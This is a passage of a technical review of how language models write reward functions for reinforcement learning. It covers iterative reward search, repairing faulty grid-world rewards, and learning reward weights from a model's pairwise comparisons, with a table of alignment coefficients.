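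Later systems have improved the search. *R^2E* (2026) criticises Eureka for producing rewards that are too alike and for building on the latest round even when an earlier one was better. It instead keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) reports that its rewards beat human experts' in nearly all tasks even with the small language model GPT-4o mini, whereas Eureka's didn't, particularly in tasks where robots walk or run.

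Models can also repair a faulty reward with far fewer attempts, at least in some discrete tasks. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies small grid worlds in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt often failed, either because the agent could keep collecting small bonuses without finishing, like the cart that waits by the door, or because the code misread the information the simulator provided. When the researchers gave the model training results and a description of common faults, up to three revisions produced large gains. In one task, agents reached the goal 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% without any shaping.

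Part of this gain came from telling the model about common faults. When the first attempt included the same advice, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. The method also brought no robust improvement in two continuous running tasks. Its main warning sign was a high reward with a low success rate, but these tasks have no success event from which to calculate that rate.

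### Weights from a written description

In September 2026 tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the rewards that Gemini 3 wrote directly from a description often ranked runs poorly. Gemini 3 had no score to check its rewards against, whereas Eureka and RF-Agent, which were successful, could test hundreds of rewards against a known goal. Language models seem to be better at finding a reward that helps an agent learn than at working out which behaviour people want.

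The researchers instead have the language model compare runs, and they learn the weights from its answers. First, two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a small set of features and estimate the range of each feature's total. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the rules. A program then invents runs by choosing totals at random within those ranges. Among pairs of runs that differ in at most two features, it looks for those that would best narrow down the weights. Gemini reads the description of the goal and picks the better run in each pair by a majority of three votes. The program then fits weights to these choices.

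The table gives the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when a learned reward ranks runs exactly as the true reward does. The "realistic" descriptions resemble what a careful person might write, and the "detailed" ones are probably more exact than that.

| True reward | Realistic: written directly | Realistic: weights learned | Detailed: written directly | Detailed: weights learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
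| Glucose, mainly health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, mainly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Learning the weights helped most where writing the reward directly worked badly. Each figure is an average of only three attempts, and the three averaged to get 0.27 varied widely. But the gap was just as large with the detailed description, where the attempts varied less. When the true reward was average speed, the model could write it directly because there was nothing to trade off. The method failed on the other traffic reward, which combines speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration. With the realistic description, its learned weights ranked runs worse than the reward Gemini wrote directly.

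The comparison doesn't show that asking for preferences caused the improvement, because the learned rewards also had features from a long structured conversation, and the method used many more calls to the model. A separate test, in which the true reward supplied the answers, shows how much the features matter. With the designed features, the coefficient was 0.74 for the first glucose reward and 0.71 for the second. With the simulator's raw measurements as features, it fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Many of those measurements were irrelevant to the goal, and the program wasted questions on them.

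In that test, the program learned from 2,000 comparisons, far more than most people would be willing to make. Some of the invented runs may also be physically impossible. For the cart, the program could invent a 100-metre trip that takes 10 seconds and has a v² total of 250, when the lowest possible total for that time is 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people can judge such runs sensibly.
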